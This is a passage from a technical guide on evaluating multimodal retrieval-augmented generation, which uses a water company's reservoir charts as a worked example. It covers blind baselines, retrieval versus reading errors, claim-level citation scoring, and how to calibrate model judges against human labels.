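The prompt should stay the same in the blind run. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image but keeps the same prompt and scoring rules. Many benchmark builders instead tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and accuracy was lower on all three when the model was asked to guess. A filter that asks for guesses will therefore miss some questions that can be answered without the image. The images also have to be removed completely. In *Seeing without Looking*, partly blacking out the images lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 0.94 to 0.88 in one setting and 0.78 in another, because much of the evidence was still visible.

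*Jako Tako or Fluent?* adds the opposite control, which keeps the image and removes the question. In a multiple-choice test, this shows whether the options alone reveal the answer.

#### Discarding or labelling leaks

A model that correctly answers a multiple-choice question without the image may have guessed, so one such answer is weak evidence that the text leaks the answer. Asadi and colleagues propose a filter, B-Clean, that discards every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. It removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Some of those removals must be due to luck, because three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% of a benchmark with no leaks. The remaining questions may also be unrepresentative. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter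 probably kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating scores on the cleaned sets as absolute.

Yuan and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They collect 40 blind answers per question, eight from each of five models, and discard the question if more than 50% are correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. The company's questions have short free-text answers, which are harder to guess, so a lower threshold makes sense.

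Leaked questions are still useful if they are labeled, because employees will ask them too, and a correct answer from a caption helps those employees. The evaluator can mark each question as caption-answerable, text-answerable, answerable from prior knowledge or image-dependent, and report a separate score for each group, since a combined score would not measure image understanding.

If a model is used to filter the questions, its score without the image will be low by construction on the questions that remain. The reported baseline should come from the questions before filtering or from a model that wasn't used to filter them.

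The labels also depend on the system. A new captioning model may include a value that the old one left out, and a better OCR engine may recover a table that used to be unreadable. Either change means rerunning the text search, at least for the affected files.

Questions that every model gets wrong are worth checking. Yuan and colleagues found 695 such questions across their 18 benchmarks, and on inspection 27.8% of them had wrong reference answers, ambiguous wording or a scorer that rejected correct answers.

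### How the checks change a result

Jonah and colleagues compared figure questions with and without this kind of verification. Their first collection was 1,000 pages of scientific articles from a dataset called PubLayNet. They wrote 35 questions from machine-written captions and 35 from the image crops, and checked the second set for answers available in text. The text-only system gave the generator the three best text passages. The multimodal system added the top-ranked figure or table as pixels. Accuracy was as follows:

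| Generator | Caption-answerable, text only | Caption-answerable, with images | Pixel-only, text only | Pixel-only, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.200 | 0.371 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.143 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.171 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.086 |

An evaluator who used only the caption-answerable questions would report an accuracy of 0.257 to 0.371 for the multimodal system, but it reached only 0.057 to 0.114 on the verified questions. The caption itself contained the answer to 25 of the 34 caption-answerable questions with a usable reference, and to none of the pixel-only questions.

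The two sets also require different kinds of answers, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. In the pixel-only set, 23 answers were values from single table cells, compared with one in the caption-answerable set. Reading one number from a small table is harder than saying what a figure shows, which must account for some of the drop. Subtracting the blind baseline gives a fairer comparison. Images added three to six correct answers out of 35 on the caption-answerable questions and two to four on the pixel-only ones. For the two Llama models, the gain was the same on both sets. Most of the caption-answerable set's apparent advantage was already present without images.

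The pipeline stored tables as images and also ran OCR on them, so better OCR might have captured some of these cell values in the text. Whether a question is "pixel-only" therefore depends on the particular text index used.

The second collection, SPIQA, contains 100 computer-science papers, with text taken from the source files instead of OCR. Jonah and colleagues wrote 35 figure questions from the crops. The checks rejected nine, five because the answer was in the caption and four because it was in the text of the paper. At that rate, the water company would have to write about 130 questions to keep 96.

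Even the 26 questions that passed had a blind score above zero, since the text-only system answered two or three of them, depending on the generator. The multimodal system answered between zero and two, so images brought no gain. Jonah and colleagues suspect that the generators relied on prior knowledge, because the papers are widely available online. Another of their results also suggests this. When the retriever missed part of the evidence, the generators still correctly answered 58% of the text questions that needed two SPIQA papers, but none of the PubLayNet questions that needed several passages.

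Text benchmarks have this problem too. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), three models answered 31–78% of the questions in established RAG benchmarks with no retrieved text. On one of those benchmarks, newly generated questions reduced GPT-5's share to 1.4%. Models are less likely to have seen a company's unpublished documents in training, but the company can't assume this about annual reports it has put online.

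#### What zero out of 35 can show

No generator answered any of the 35 pixel-only questions from text. This doesn't prove that the true blind rate is zero. If a system answers a share p of such questions correctly, the chance that it fails on all 35 is (1 − p)³⁵. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{35} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/35} \approx 0.082$$

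A true rate of about 8% is therefore still compatible with the result. (A common shortcut, 3/n, gives 8.6%, and the Wilson interval from the previous section would reach 9.9% because it is two-sided.) The four generators' answers don't count as 140 independent trials, since all four answered the same 35 questions from the same passages. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 questions with no correct blind answers.

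The multimodal gain is just as uncertain. Llama 4 Scout did best, answering four questions correctly with images and none without. If images made no difference, each question on which the two runs disagreed would be equally likely to favour either run, and all four would favour images one time in 16. All four models gained, which is some reassurance, but they received the same retrieved images, so their results are not independent.

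The prompt's instruction to answer from the supplied evidence or abstain may have helped produce the zeros. A system that abstains is behaving well, but its blind score doesn't show how often the model could have guessed the answer.

### Separating retrieval errors from reading errors

A low score on image-dependent questions can mean that the generator never received the right image or that it couldn't read it. The two combine as

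$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a_1 + (1-r)\,a_0$$

where r is the share of questions for which the generator received the right image, a₁ its accuracy on those questions, and a₀ its accuracy on the others.

In the PubLayNet test, the generator saw only the top-ranked crop, which was the right one for 8 of the 35 pixel-only questions (0.229). Retrieval failed on the other 27. Each generator answered two to four of the 35 questions correctly. The blind score was zero, so it is reasonable to set a₀ to zero and credit all the correct answers to the eight questions with the right crop. On that assumption, a₁ is between 25% and 50%, and each generator failed on four to six of the eight.

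Both stages need work, but improving retrieval could raise accuracy more. With perfect reading and the same retriever, accuracy couldn't exceed 23%. With perfect retrieval and the same reading rate, it would be between 25% and 50%, if the other 27 figures are no harder to read than these eight. Passing three crops to the generator instead of one would raise the 23% ceiling to 37%, because the right crop was among the first three for 13 questions.

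Jonah and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a more expensive model, which answered five of the 35 correctly, two more than GPT-4o mini. This suggests that a better generator alone wouldn't solve the problem.

None of these numbers is a good estimate for a current system. The retriever was a small version of CLIP, which compresses a whole figure into one vector, while most of the questions were about a single cell. The tests by Sun and colleagues in the previous section showed that newer embedding models can do much better on image collections. The four main generators were among the cheapest available, at 8 to 15 US cents per million input tokens. There were also only 35 questions, so each answer changes accuracy by almost three points. The same calculation can be used for other systems, though the results will probably differ.

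To make this split, the water company also needs to log which images the generator received for each question. The run with the correct image supplied then measures reading on all 96 questions, not just those where the search succeeded. Shen and colleagues found that reading and reasoning remain difficult even with the correct pages supplied, with an accuracy of only 0.655 on questions that link several pieces of evidence.

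### Keeping the evidence with the question

To separate the stages, an evaluator needs to know which items answer each question. *CrossModalQA* extracted facts from Wikipedia articles and linked them in a graph whose nodes are entities and images. A language model then wrote each question from a connected part of the graph, which was kept as the question's supporting evidence. Rule-based checks and a second model pass removed questions that didn't follow the intended path or didn't need both text and images. The final dataset has 1,863 questions on 4,987 articles and 4,431 images.

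With the evidence on file, the authors could give GPT-4o the correct texts, the correct images, both or neither. The table has the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, for all questions and for three of the five types:

| What GPT-4o received | All questions | Facts identify the thing, image gives the answer | Image identifies the thing, text gives the answer | Comparing a set of images |
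|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3 | 29.8 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Correct texts | 49.8 | 31.1 | 75.7 | 17.0 |
| Correct images | 50.2 | 66.6 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Both | 66.1 | 64.2 | 77.3 | 29.2 |

On questions where the image gives the answer, the model was right 29.8% of the time without the image or any articles, and 31.1% of the time with the correct articles but no image. The articles therefore give away almost none of the answers, and nearly all of the model's score without the image comes from prior knowledge or guessing. A text search would have passed these questions as image-dependent.

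On questions where text gives the answer, the generator scores 75.7% with the correct articles alone, and adding images makes little difference. These questions need an image to find the right article, but someone who already has the article can answer without it, so they belong in a test of retrieval rather than a test of whether the generator can read pictures. Supplying the evidence can also make a question easier than intended. According to the paper, the correct image reveals which building or animal the question is about, which the system was supposed to work out from text. That could explain why images alone scored slightly higher than images with texts in the second column.

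The benchmark also shows that finding one correct source means little when a question needs several. M²RAG, a retrieval system, had at least one relevant item in its first five results for 71.0% of questions (recall@5 as defined at the start), but on average those results held only 32.2% of the evidence a question needed. Its answers exactly matched the reference on 14.2% of questions, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o without retrieval. On a score that gives partial credit, the two were nearly equal, at 27.5 and 27.6. For questions that need several sources, the evaluator should count how often the system finds all of them.

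#### Images that are relevant but useless

Labeling an image "relevant" isn't enough, because a relevant image may not help answer the question. A photograph of Northfield reservoir is relevant to the question about its lowest month, and so is the chart for 2022, but neither contains the answer. In *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about a dog's breed. The retriever favors a picture of another dog because both dogs have their tongues out, but the second dog is a different breed, so the picture doesn't help.

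They define the utility of an image c for a question q as the amount by which it changes the model's distribution over answers Y:

$$\text{Utility}(c) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid c, q)\,\|\,P(Y \mid q)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the image leaves the model's answer probabilities unchanged. It is large when the chart moves the model from an even spread over twelve months to September, but also when a misleading image moves it to May. Luo and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that the candidates do no harm. An evaluator who has the reference answers can instead check directly whether the image makes the correct answer more or less likely.

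In experiments on two benchmarks, poorly chosen images sometimes lowered models' scores. On MRAG-Bench, a benchmark of questions about pictures, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 59.4% with no retrieved image and 57.8% with images chosen by CLIP. Three of the other four models also lost accuracy, by up to two points. On Visual-RAG, images chosen by the same version of CLIP raised all five models' scores, by 0.8 to 13.4 points.

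When the company labels its evidence, it should mark as correct every image that a person can answer the question from, and no others. The Northfield chart may appear in the annual report, in a slide deck and on the website. If only one copy is labeled, a retriever that finds another gets no credit for a correct result. For this reason, Shen and colleagues searched every page of the source document, and human annotators still had to correct 8% of the labels.

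## Judging whether an image supports the answer

Once the water company has written its figure questions and labeled the correct images, it can check automatically whether an answer contains "September". Checking the citation takes more work, because a correct answer can cite an image that doesn't support it, and longer answers mix claims from several sources. The evaluator therefore needs a judge, either a person or a model, to decide whether the cited image supports each claim.

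### Where text metrics break down

ALCE, ARGUE and RAGAS are established methods for scoring text answers against text sources. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) adapted all three to video in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* and compared them with their own framework, MIRAGE. (The framework is unrelated to *Mirage*, the study of missing images by Asadi and colleagues.) Each of the older methods has a step that assumes text.

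ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites and uses a model to judge whether the joined text supports the sentence. To find superfluous citations, it removes one passage at a time and repeats the check. Videos are much harder to join. Martin and colleagues started at one frame per second and halved the frame rate until the cited videos fit in the graphics card's memory. Still images are smaller, and current vision-language models accept several in one request, but the judge, like the generator, needs charts at a readable size.

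RAGAS calculates context relevance by dividing the number of retrieved sentences that help answer the question by the total number of sentences retrieved. An image has no equivalent total. A chart of three reservoirs over twelve months, for example, contains 36 values and hundreds of possible comparisons between them. Martin and colleagues used a detailed model-written description in place of the total. They also found that models often returned "insufficient information" for videos in which people had found relevant facts. Faithfulness, another RAGAS measure, is easier to apply to images. It is a test of whether everything the system retrieved, taken together, supports each statement in the answer, so it needs only a judge that can read images.

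ARGUE checks each sentence against each of its citations separately. Suppose an answer reads "Northfield was lowest in September and Eastmoor in October" and cites one chart for each reservoir. Neither chart supports the whole sentence, so both citations fail even though both claims are correct. ALCE would accept the sentence because it checks it against the two charts together. But if the October claim were wrong, ALCE would give no credit for the correct September claim.

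Some parts of these methods need no change because they compare text with text, whatever the original source was. ALCE measures how many facts from a reference answer appear in the system's answer, and ARGUE measures how many prepared questions the answer covers.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

MIRAGE scores subclaims, short statements that are each true or false on their own. A language model splits every sentence of the answer into subclaims and adds whatever each one needs to make sense alone, so "it lifted the ban" becomes "the company lifted the hosepipe ban". The judge then gives each subclaim c a score s between 0 and 1 for how well a piece of evidence supports it.

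InfoF1 measures the quality of the information and ignores the citations. Its precision is the share of the answer's subclaims, C_P, that the relevant sources R support. Its recall is the share of the subclaims in a reference answer, C_R, that appear in the system's answer P:

$$\text{InfoP} = \frac{1}{|C_P|}\sum_{c\in C_P} s(c,R), \qquad \text{InfoR} = \frac{1}{|C_R|}\sum_{c\in C_R} s(c,P)$$

CiteF1 measures the quality of the citations. Its precision compares each subclaim only with D_c, the sources that its sentence cites. Its recall starts from each reference subclaim and the sources that confirm it, V_c. The answer gets credit only if one of its sentences states the subclaim and cites one of those sources:

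$$\text{CiteP} = \frac{1}{|C_P|}\sum_{c\in C_P} s(c,D_c), \qquad \text{CiteR} = \frac{1}{|C_R|}\sum_{c\in C_R}\, \max_{d\in V_c}\, \max_{t\in S_d}\, s(c,t)$$

Here S_d is the set of sentences in the answer that cite source d. Each F1 combines its precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low.

Suppose an employee asks what happened at Northfield in the summer of 2023. The collection contains the chart of monthly levels and a scanned notice that announces a hosepipe ban from August but gives no end date. The system answers: "Northfield was lowest in September, at 41% of capacity [chart]. The company banned hosepipes in August [chart]. It lifted the ban in November [notice]."

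| Subclaim | Cited source | Any source supports it | The cited source supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield was lowest in September | Chart | 1 | 1 |
| The lowest level was 41% of capacity | Chart | 1 | 1 |
| The company banned hosepipes in August | Chart | 1 | 0 |
| The company lifted the ban in November | Notice | 0 | 0 |

Information precision is 3/4 = 0.75, and citation precision is 2/4 = 0.50. Suppose the reference answer contains the first three subclaims and two others: the level recovered to 80% by December, and the ban covered car washing. The system's answer includes three of these five, so InfoR is 0.60. Only the first two have a confirming citation, so CiteR is 0.40. InfoF1 is then 0.67 and CiteF1 is 0.44.

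A judge that reads only the chart's title would reject the first two citations as well, and CiteP would fall from 0.50 to 0 for the same answer. CiteR would stay at 0.40, because for that metric the judge compares two texts and uses an existing list of valid sources. An evaluator who reports only CiteR could therefore miss that the judge never saw the chart.

Martin and colleagues also describe a cheaper version that replaces each source with a written list of what it shows. Like any description of an image, such a list can leave out details, and the judge will reject correct claims about them. They recommend the lists for quick checks and direct comparison with the sources for a full evaluation.

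For video, MIRAGE's judge compared each subclaim with one source at a time and kept the highest score. This method can't confirm that the Northfield reservoir fell further than Eastmoor if each has its own chart. With still images, the evaluator can show the judge both charts together. MIRAGE also doesn't score statements that the sources lack an answer, so abstentions need the separate test in the next section.

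#### Agreement with human judgments

Martin and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings agree. On their scale, identical rankings score 100, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −100. On RAGTIME, a text-only test of report writing, MIRAGE scored 77.7 for coverage and 79.2 for citation support, compared with 54.9 and 66.3 for ARGUE.

The video test used articles on ten topics, produced by three versions of one system. When people did the checking, InfoF1 agreed fairly well with human ratings of overall quality (65.7 on average). But those quality ratings were only weakly related to whether the videos supported the claims (11.9), so a company can't substitute user ratings for checking support.

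Results were less consistent when a model was the judge. When Qwen3.5 compared claims with the videos, InfoP's agreement with the human support checks was 73.3, but CiteP's was only 26.7. Agreement was slightly negative for the citation scores of ALCE and ARGUE, and 3.0 for RAGAS. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so random rankings averaged over ten topics would have a standard error of about 20 points. InfoP's 73.3 is clearly above chance, but CiteP's 26.7 could be luck. With another model, CLUE, as the judge, agreement was 20.0 for InfoP and −6.7 for CiteP.

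On a second video dataset, most of the scores had close to zero or negative agreement with quality ratings. InfoR's agreement fell from 66.6 on the first dataset to −19.9. The evidence for MIRAGE is therefore strong for text but much weaker for automatic scoring of video.

Accuracy depends heavily on the judge model. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, correctly judged 64.0% of text claims but only 22.1% of video claims. Half of the video claims were true, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached 73.3% on text and 79.6% on video, and the much smaller CLUE reached 63.9% and 74.6%. The low video score therefore reflects a weakness of Qwen2.5-VL, and a team can easily check whether its own judge shares it.

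All the non-text tests used audio and video, so they are only indirect evidence about still images. In the accuracy tests, the judges received one video frame every two seconds, at no more than 256 by 256 pixels. That may be enough to recognize a flood but not to read a chart's axis.

### Judging claims against still images

MM-RAGChecker, the claim checker in *MRAG-Suite*, works on still images, including charts, slides, scanned pages and photographs. It first splits a long answer into claims. A model then compares each claim with up to three retrieved images and three text passages, and it receives the images themselves instead of captions. For each pair of claim and item, it returns entailment if the item shows the claim is true, contradiction if the item shows it is false, and neutral otherwise.

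The last stage combines these verdicts. A claim counts as entailed if any item entails it, as contradicted if no item entails it but at least one contradicts it, and as neutral otherwise. Faithfulness is again the share of claims that are supported, which here means entailed, and the hallucination rate is the share that are neutral.

Under these rules, one supporting item outweighs any number of contradicting ones. If a caption gives August as the lowest month and the chart shows September, the claim that August was lowest counts as entailed. Contradicted claims also don't count as hallucinations, so an answer that misreads every value in a chart could have a hallucination rate of zero. An evaluator who adopts this design should report contradictions separately and have a person review claims with mixed verdicts.

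Ji's published numbers are less useful than the design. The discussion section reports a hallucination rate of 32% for LLaVA, but the detailed results range from 37% to 77% across the eight datasets. In some rows, faithfulness and the hallucination rate add up to more than 100%, which is impossible under the definitions. Ji mentions spot checks of the judge but doesn't report how often it agreed with people.

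That missing rate matters when comparing images with text. On WebQA, a dataset of questions about web images and text, Claude 3.5 had a hallucination rate of 26.6% for images and 98.8% for text. The lower rate for images may mean that the answers came from the images, or that the judge accepts claims about images too easily. Only human labels can distinguish between these explanations.

Song, Park and Kim (2025), in *MAVIS*, also compared image and text sources. They used the TREC judges' scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 to score long answers to questions about users' photographs, with citations to both text and images. The models supported their claims less well with images than with text. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and Song and colleagues report that the scores correlate strongly with human judgments. But this finding also depends on GPT-4.1 being about as accurate on images as on text. The smaller open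 models they tried as dataset filters were poor at both, with best F1 scores of 53.7 for text and 50.1 for images on a small set of hand-labeled examples.

#### Useful evidence and supporting evidence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEG-RAG*, score an item d by how much it raises a model's confidence in the correct answer y to a question x:

$$\text{MEG}(d \mid x) = S(y \mid x, d) - S(y \mid x)$$

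S is the average log-probability the model gives to the informative words of the answer, leaving out words such as "the" and "is". Unlike the utility measure of Luo and colleagues in the previous section, this score turns negative when an item misleads the model. When Wang and colleagues scored the raw items for the *MEG-RAG* training data, 6.5% were useful by this measure, 12.9% were misleading, and the rest made little difference. They discarded this last group.

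The score is meant for choosing evidence and can't replace a support test. If the model's confidence that Northfield was lowest in September is already high, the chart hardly raises it and scores near zero, although it fully supports the answer. If the 2022 chart also has its lowest point in September, it could score high without supporting any claim about 2023.

#### Citations to part of an image

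When a system cites a long PDF or a crowded slide, the reader still has to find the evidence. Some systems therefore cite a bounding box, a rectangle around the relevant part of a page. *Chain of Evidence* (2026) extends this method from questions with a single source to questions that need evidence from several documents.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to answer 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs and to draw a box around the supporting evidence. Their strict score gives credit only when the answer and the cited region are both correct. GPT-5.4 had an average answer score of 87.1 out of 100 and a strict score of 59.0, while Qwen3.6-Plus had 85.9 and 17.5. A test of the answers alone would have rated the two models almost equal. A model that gives a wrong box may still have read the right chart and given poor coordinates, but the user can't check the answer against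 what is in the box.

These gaps mostly concern text, because only 7% of the essential evidence was in images and 22% in tables. Small models can have trouble producing boxes at all. In *DocAttriBench* (2026), the boxes from the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 averaged about 10% precision and 10% recall across seven document datasets.

Ma and colleagues tested which regions were essential by masking one element at a time and checking whether a strong model could still answer. If the lowest level appears in both a chart and a table, the model can still use one when the other is masked, so neither counts as essential. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that such repeated evidence breaks evaluations that accept only one correct region. The water company should list every region that shows the answer, just as it lists every correct image.

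People also draw boxes differently. Ma and colleagues note that annotators of ViDoRe V3 reached an average overlap of only 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical boxes. Checking whether a person could confirm the claim from what is inside the box therefore makes more sense than requiring a close match with one annotator's box.

### How often model judges agree with people

How often a model judge agrees with people depends on how much it has to work out for itself. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), the judge received the image, the question and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the tested model's answer meant the same as the correct one. It agreed with a human annotator on 342 of 348 answers (98.3%). In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether descriptions of visual puzzles were accurate and agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions. In *RECAP* (2026), three older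 models rated how well chains of reasoning were grounded in an image and agreed with the human annotators' majority ranking on 72% of items.

A judge of support usually has no correct answer to compare with, so the 98.3% is a poor guide to how well it will do. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the judge misses true cases or flags false ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) separates these mistakes. Two judges looked for answers in which a model described an image it hadn't received. One judge saw whatever image the model had seen, and the other read only the text. Both caught about 96% of the true cases, but the judge with the image reported a rate of 39.0% and the text-only judge 49.0%, while human annotators found 24.6%.

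These figures imply that the judge with the image correctly cleared about 80% of the other answers, and the text-only judge about 66%. Seeing the image barely changed the share of true cases caught but greatly reduced false alarms.

The labeling rules also affect how closely the image judge agrees with the annotators. When the evaluators counted unreadable answers as cases of the error, agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. The water company should decide how to label unreadable answers and partly supported claims before anyone starts labeling.

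### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the company knows how often its judge errs in each direction, it can correct the scores. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts. Specificity, q₀, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If θ is the true share of supported claims, the judge will on average accept a share p:

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

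Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 74% of the claims that cite text and 74% of the claims that cite images. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for text and only 0.60 for images. The corrected rates are

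$$\hat\theta_{\text{text}} = \frac{0.74-0.20}{0.90-0.20} \approx 0.77, \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{image}} = \frac{0.74-0.40}{0.90-0.40} = 0.68$$

Image and text claims receive the same raw score, but the share of claims that are actually supported is nine percentage points lower for images. Of 1,000 claims that cite images, 680 are supported, and the judge accepts 612 of them. It also wrongly accepts 128 of the 320 unsupported claims, so it accepts 740 in total. For text, the raw score is slightly too low because the judge wrongly rejects more claims than it wrongly accepts.

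#### How many human labels this takes

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have labeled, and that adds uncertainty. With n judged claims, m₁ labeled claims that are supported and m₀ that are unsupported, the variances of the three estimated rates are

$$V_p = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}, \qquad V_0 = \frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0}, \qquad V_1 = \frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}$$

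Lee and colleagues combine them into the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{V_p + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,V_0 + \hat\theta^2\,V_1}{\big(\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)\big)^2}$$

Suppose the company judges 400 text claims and 400 image claims, and labels another 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims of each kind. The 95% margins are about 9 points for text and 13 points for images. The difference is 9 points, with a margin of 16, so the company can't tell whether the difference is real. The company would need a little more than three times as many claims and labels for the interval to just exclude zero. Claims from the same answer also tend to be right or wrong together, so the true margins are somewhat wider. Resampling whole questions instead of single claims accounts for this.

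For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when the ratio of supported to unsupported claims is about five to two in the text example and about four to three in the image example. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the best ratio from a pilot of about ten labels of each type.

The annotators should open the full-size image and label each claim without seeing the judge's verdict. The sample has to include claims that the judge rejected, because checking only the accepted ones would miss any supported claims that it rejected by mistake.

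#### Why text and images need separate calibration

The company could save money by calibrating its judge only on text and applying the same correction to images. In the example, it would report 0.77 for images instead of 0.68. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a claim is supported. That condition probably fails when the judge evaluates charts instead of paragraphs, and it may also fail when the judge evaluates a crowded map instead of a simple bar chart.

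*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared calibration can go wrong when the condition fails. Fiedler compared two models on text-only exam questions from multiple subjects and applied the same correction to both. In one subject, the corrected estimate confidently favored the worse model. The cause was a difference in the judge's quality, which he measures by J, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The correction divides by J, so small calibration errors have large effects when J is low.

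In the water company's example, J is 0.70 for text and 0.50 for images. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between them, with intervals. Fiedler compared models rather than kinds of evidence, but the arithmetic is the same. When J is very low, he advises treating all the estimates with more caution, since changing the formula won't make a poor judge reliable.

Newer calibration methods still need image labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to reduce a judge's errors across groups, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. If the company labels only claims about text, its claims about images would be such a group.

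### Using one model family as generator and judge

A generator and a judge from the same model family may make the same mistakes. If both tend to confuse two similar colors in a chart's legend, the generator will read the wrong line and the judge will confirm its reading. The judge may catch errors that people invented for a test and still miss the ones this generator makes. Calibration claims should therefore be based on answers from the system under test.

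Such overlaps are common in published work. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge answers from several models, including GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues used strong models such as Gemini 3 Flash to collect the evidence for *CiteVQA*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then came first with a strict score of 76.0. It may be the best model, but a tendency to select the same regions as the models that collected the evidence could also have helped.

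It is hard to prove from scores alone that a judge overlooks mistakes by models from its own family. In Fiedler's biology test, a judge from the Gemma family had a J of 0.18 on answers from a Gemma model and 0.53 on answers from a Qwen model. Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, showed a similar gap, with 0.09 and 0.38, so the Gemma model's answers may just have been harder to judge.

A second judge from another model family is a sensible check, but it doesn't catch every shared error. In *VRIQ*, Claude Opus 4.8 relabeled all the descriptions without seeing GPT-5.2's verdicts, and the two agreed on 97.4% of them. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the human annotators on 7.2% of the descriptions. Because the two models differed on only 2.6%, they must have given the same verdict against the annotators on at least 4.6%, or about two thirds of GPT-5.2's disagreements with people. Some of those may be human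 mistakes, but agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between either model and people.

The company can also run an image-blind test on the judge. It takes claims the judge accepted, withholds the cited chart or replaces it with the chart for another year, and runs the judge again. If the judge still accepts most of the claims, it is relying on what sounds plausible or on nearby text that reveals the answer. Charts from other years work well as replacements because they look almost the same but show different values. A person should first remove any claim that is true of both charts.

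## Testing for misread images and for conflicts between image and text

A calibrated judge can tell the water company how many of its answers lack support, but the company also has to know what went wrong before it can fix anything. Five kinds of error need no attacker:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread value or label | The system follows the Eastmoor line in a chart and reports it as Northfield's. |
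| Wrong object or person | It takes a photograph of the Eastmoor dam for the Northfield dam. |
| Outdated image | It answers a question about 2023 from the 2022 chart. |
| Real image with a false caption | A web page shows a genuine photograph of a dry lakebed from 2018 under the caption "Northfield, September 2023", and the system repeats the caption. |
| Text that overrides the image | The chart has its low point in September, a paragraph drafted on 2 September gives August, and the system answers "August". |

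Misread values and misidentified objects show up in the run that supplies the correct image. To catch outdated images, the evaluator checks whether each chart's date reaches the generator, since a chart cropped without its title may show no year. False captions and text that overrides the image are harder to test for, because the system may read the image correctly and still give the wrong answer.

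### Real images with false captions

Even a model that describes the lakebed photograph perfectly can't tell from the pixels that the caption is false. It has to find out where and when the picture was taken. The AVerImaTeC shared task, a competition at the 2026 FEVER workshop on fact-checking, tests this on real cases. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 claims with images, all from published fact-checks. For about two thirds of the 352 test claims, the fact-checkers had used reverse image search, which finds other web pages that show the same picture.

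A system receives the claim, its images and details such as the date. It returns up to ten pieces of evidence and one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A correct verdict counts only if the evidence is good enough:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v_i = v_i^{*}]\cdot \mathbb{1}[E_i \ge 0.3]$$

Here v_i is the system's verdict on claim i, v_i* is the correct verdict, and E_i is the share of the human-collected evidence that the system also found. A model matches the system's evidence to the human-collected evidence. Where the human-collected evidence includes an image, the system's image must score at least 8 out of 10 for visual similarity to count as a match.

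Without the evidence condition, a system could score well by always answering "refuted", because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. "Refuted" is the correct verdict for 78% of the test claims and 93% of the development claims. *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second. Its verdicts were correct for 90.1% of the development claims, slightly fewer than if it had always answered "refuted". With the evidence condition, its score was 44.7%.

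On the test set, the winning system scored 0.5455 and the runner-up 0.5369, a difference of three claims (192 against 189). Third place scored 0.3466 and the organizers' baseline 0.1136. *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner as a group of vision-language models that share the work of analyzing evidence, asking and answering questions, and reaching a verdict.

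All the systems did badly when the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. On claims with insufficient evidence, the winner scored zero and the baseline scored highest, at 0.19. On claims with conflicting evidence, the winner scored 0.29 and every other system scored zero. These figures are rough because the test set has only about 21 claims of the first kind and seven of the second.

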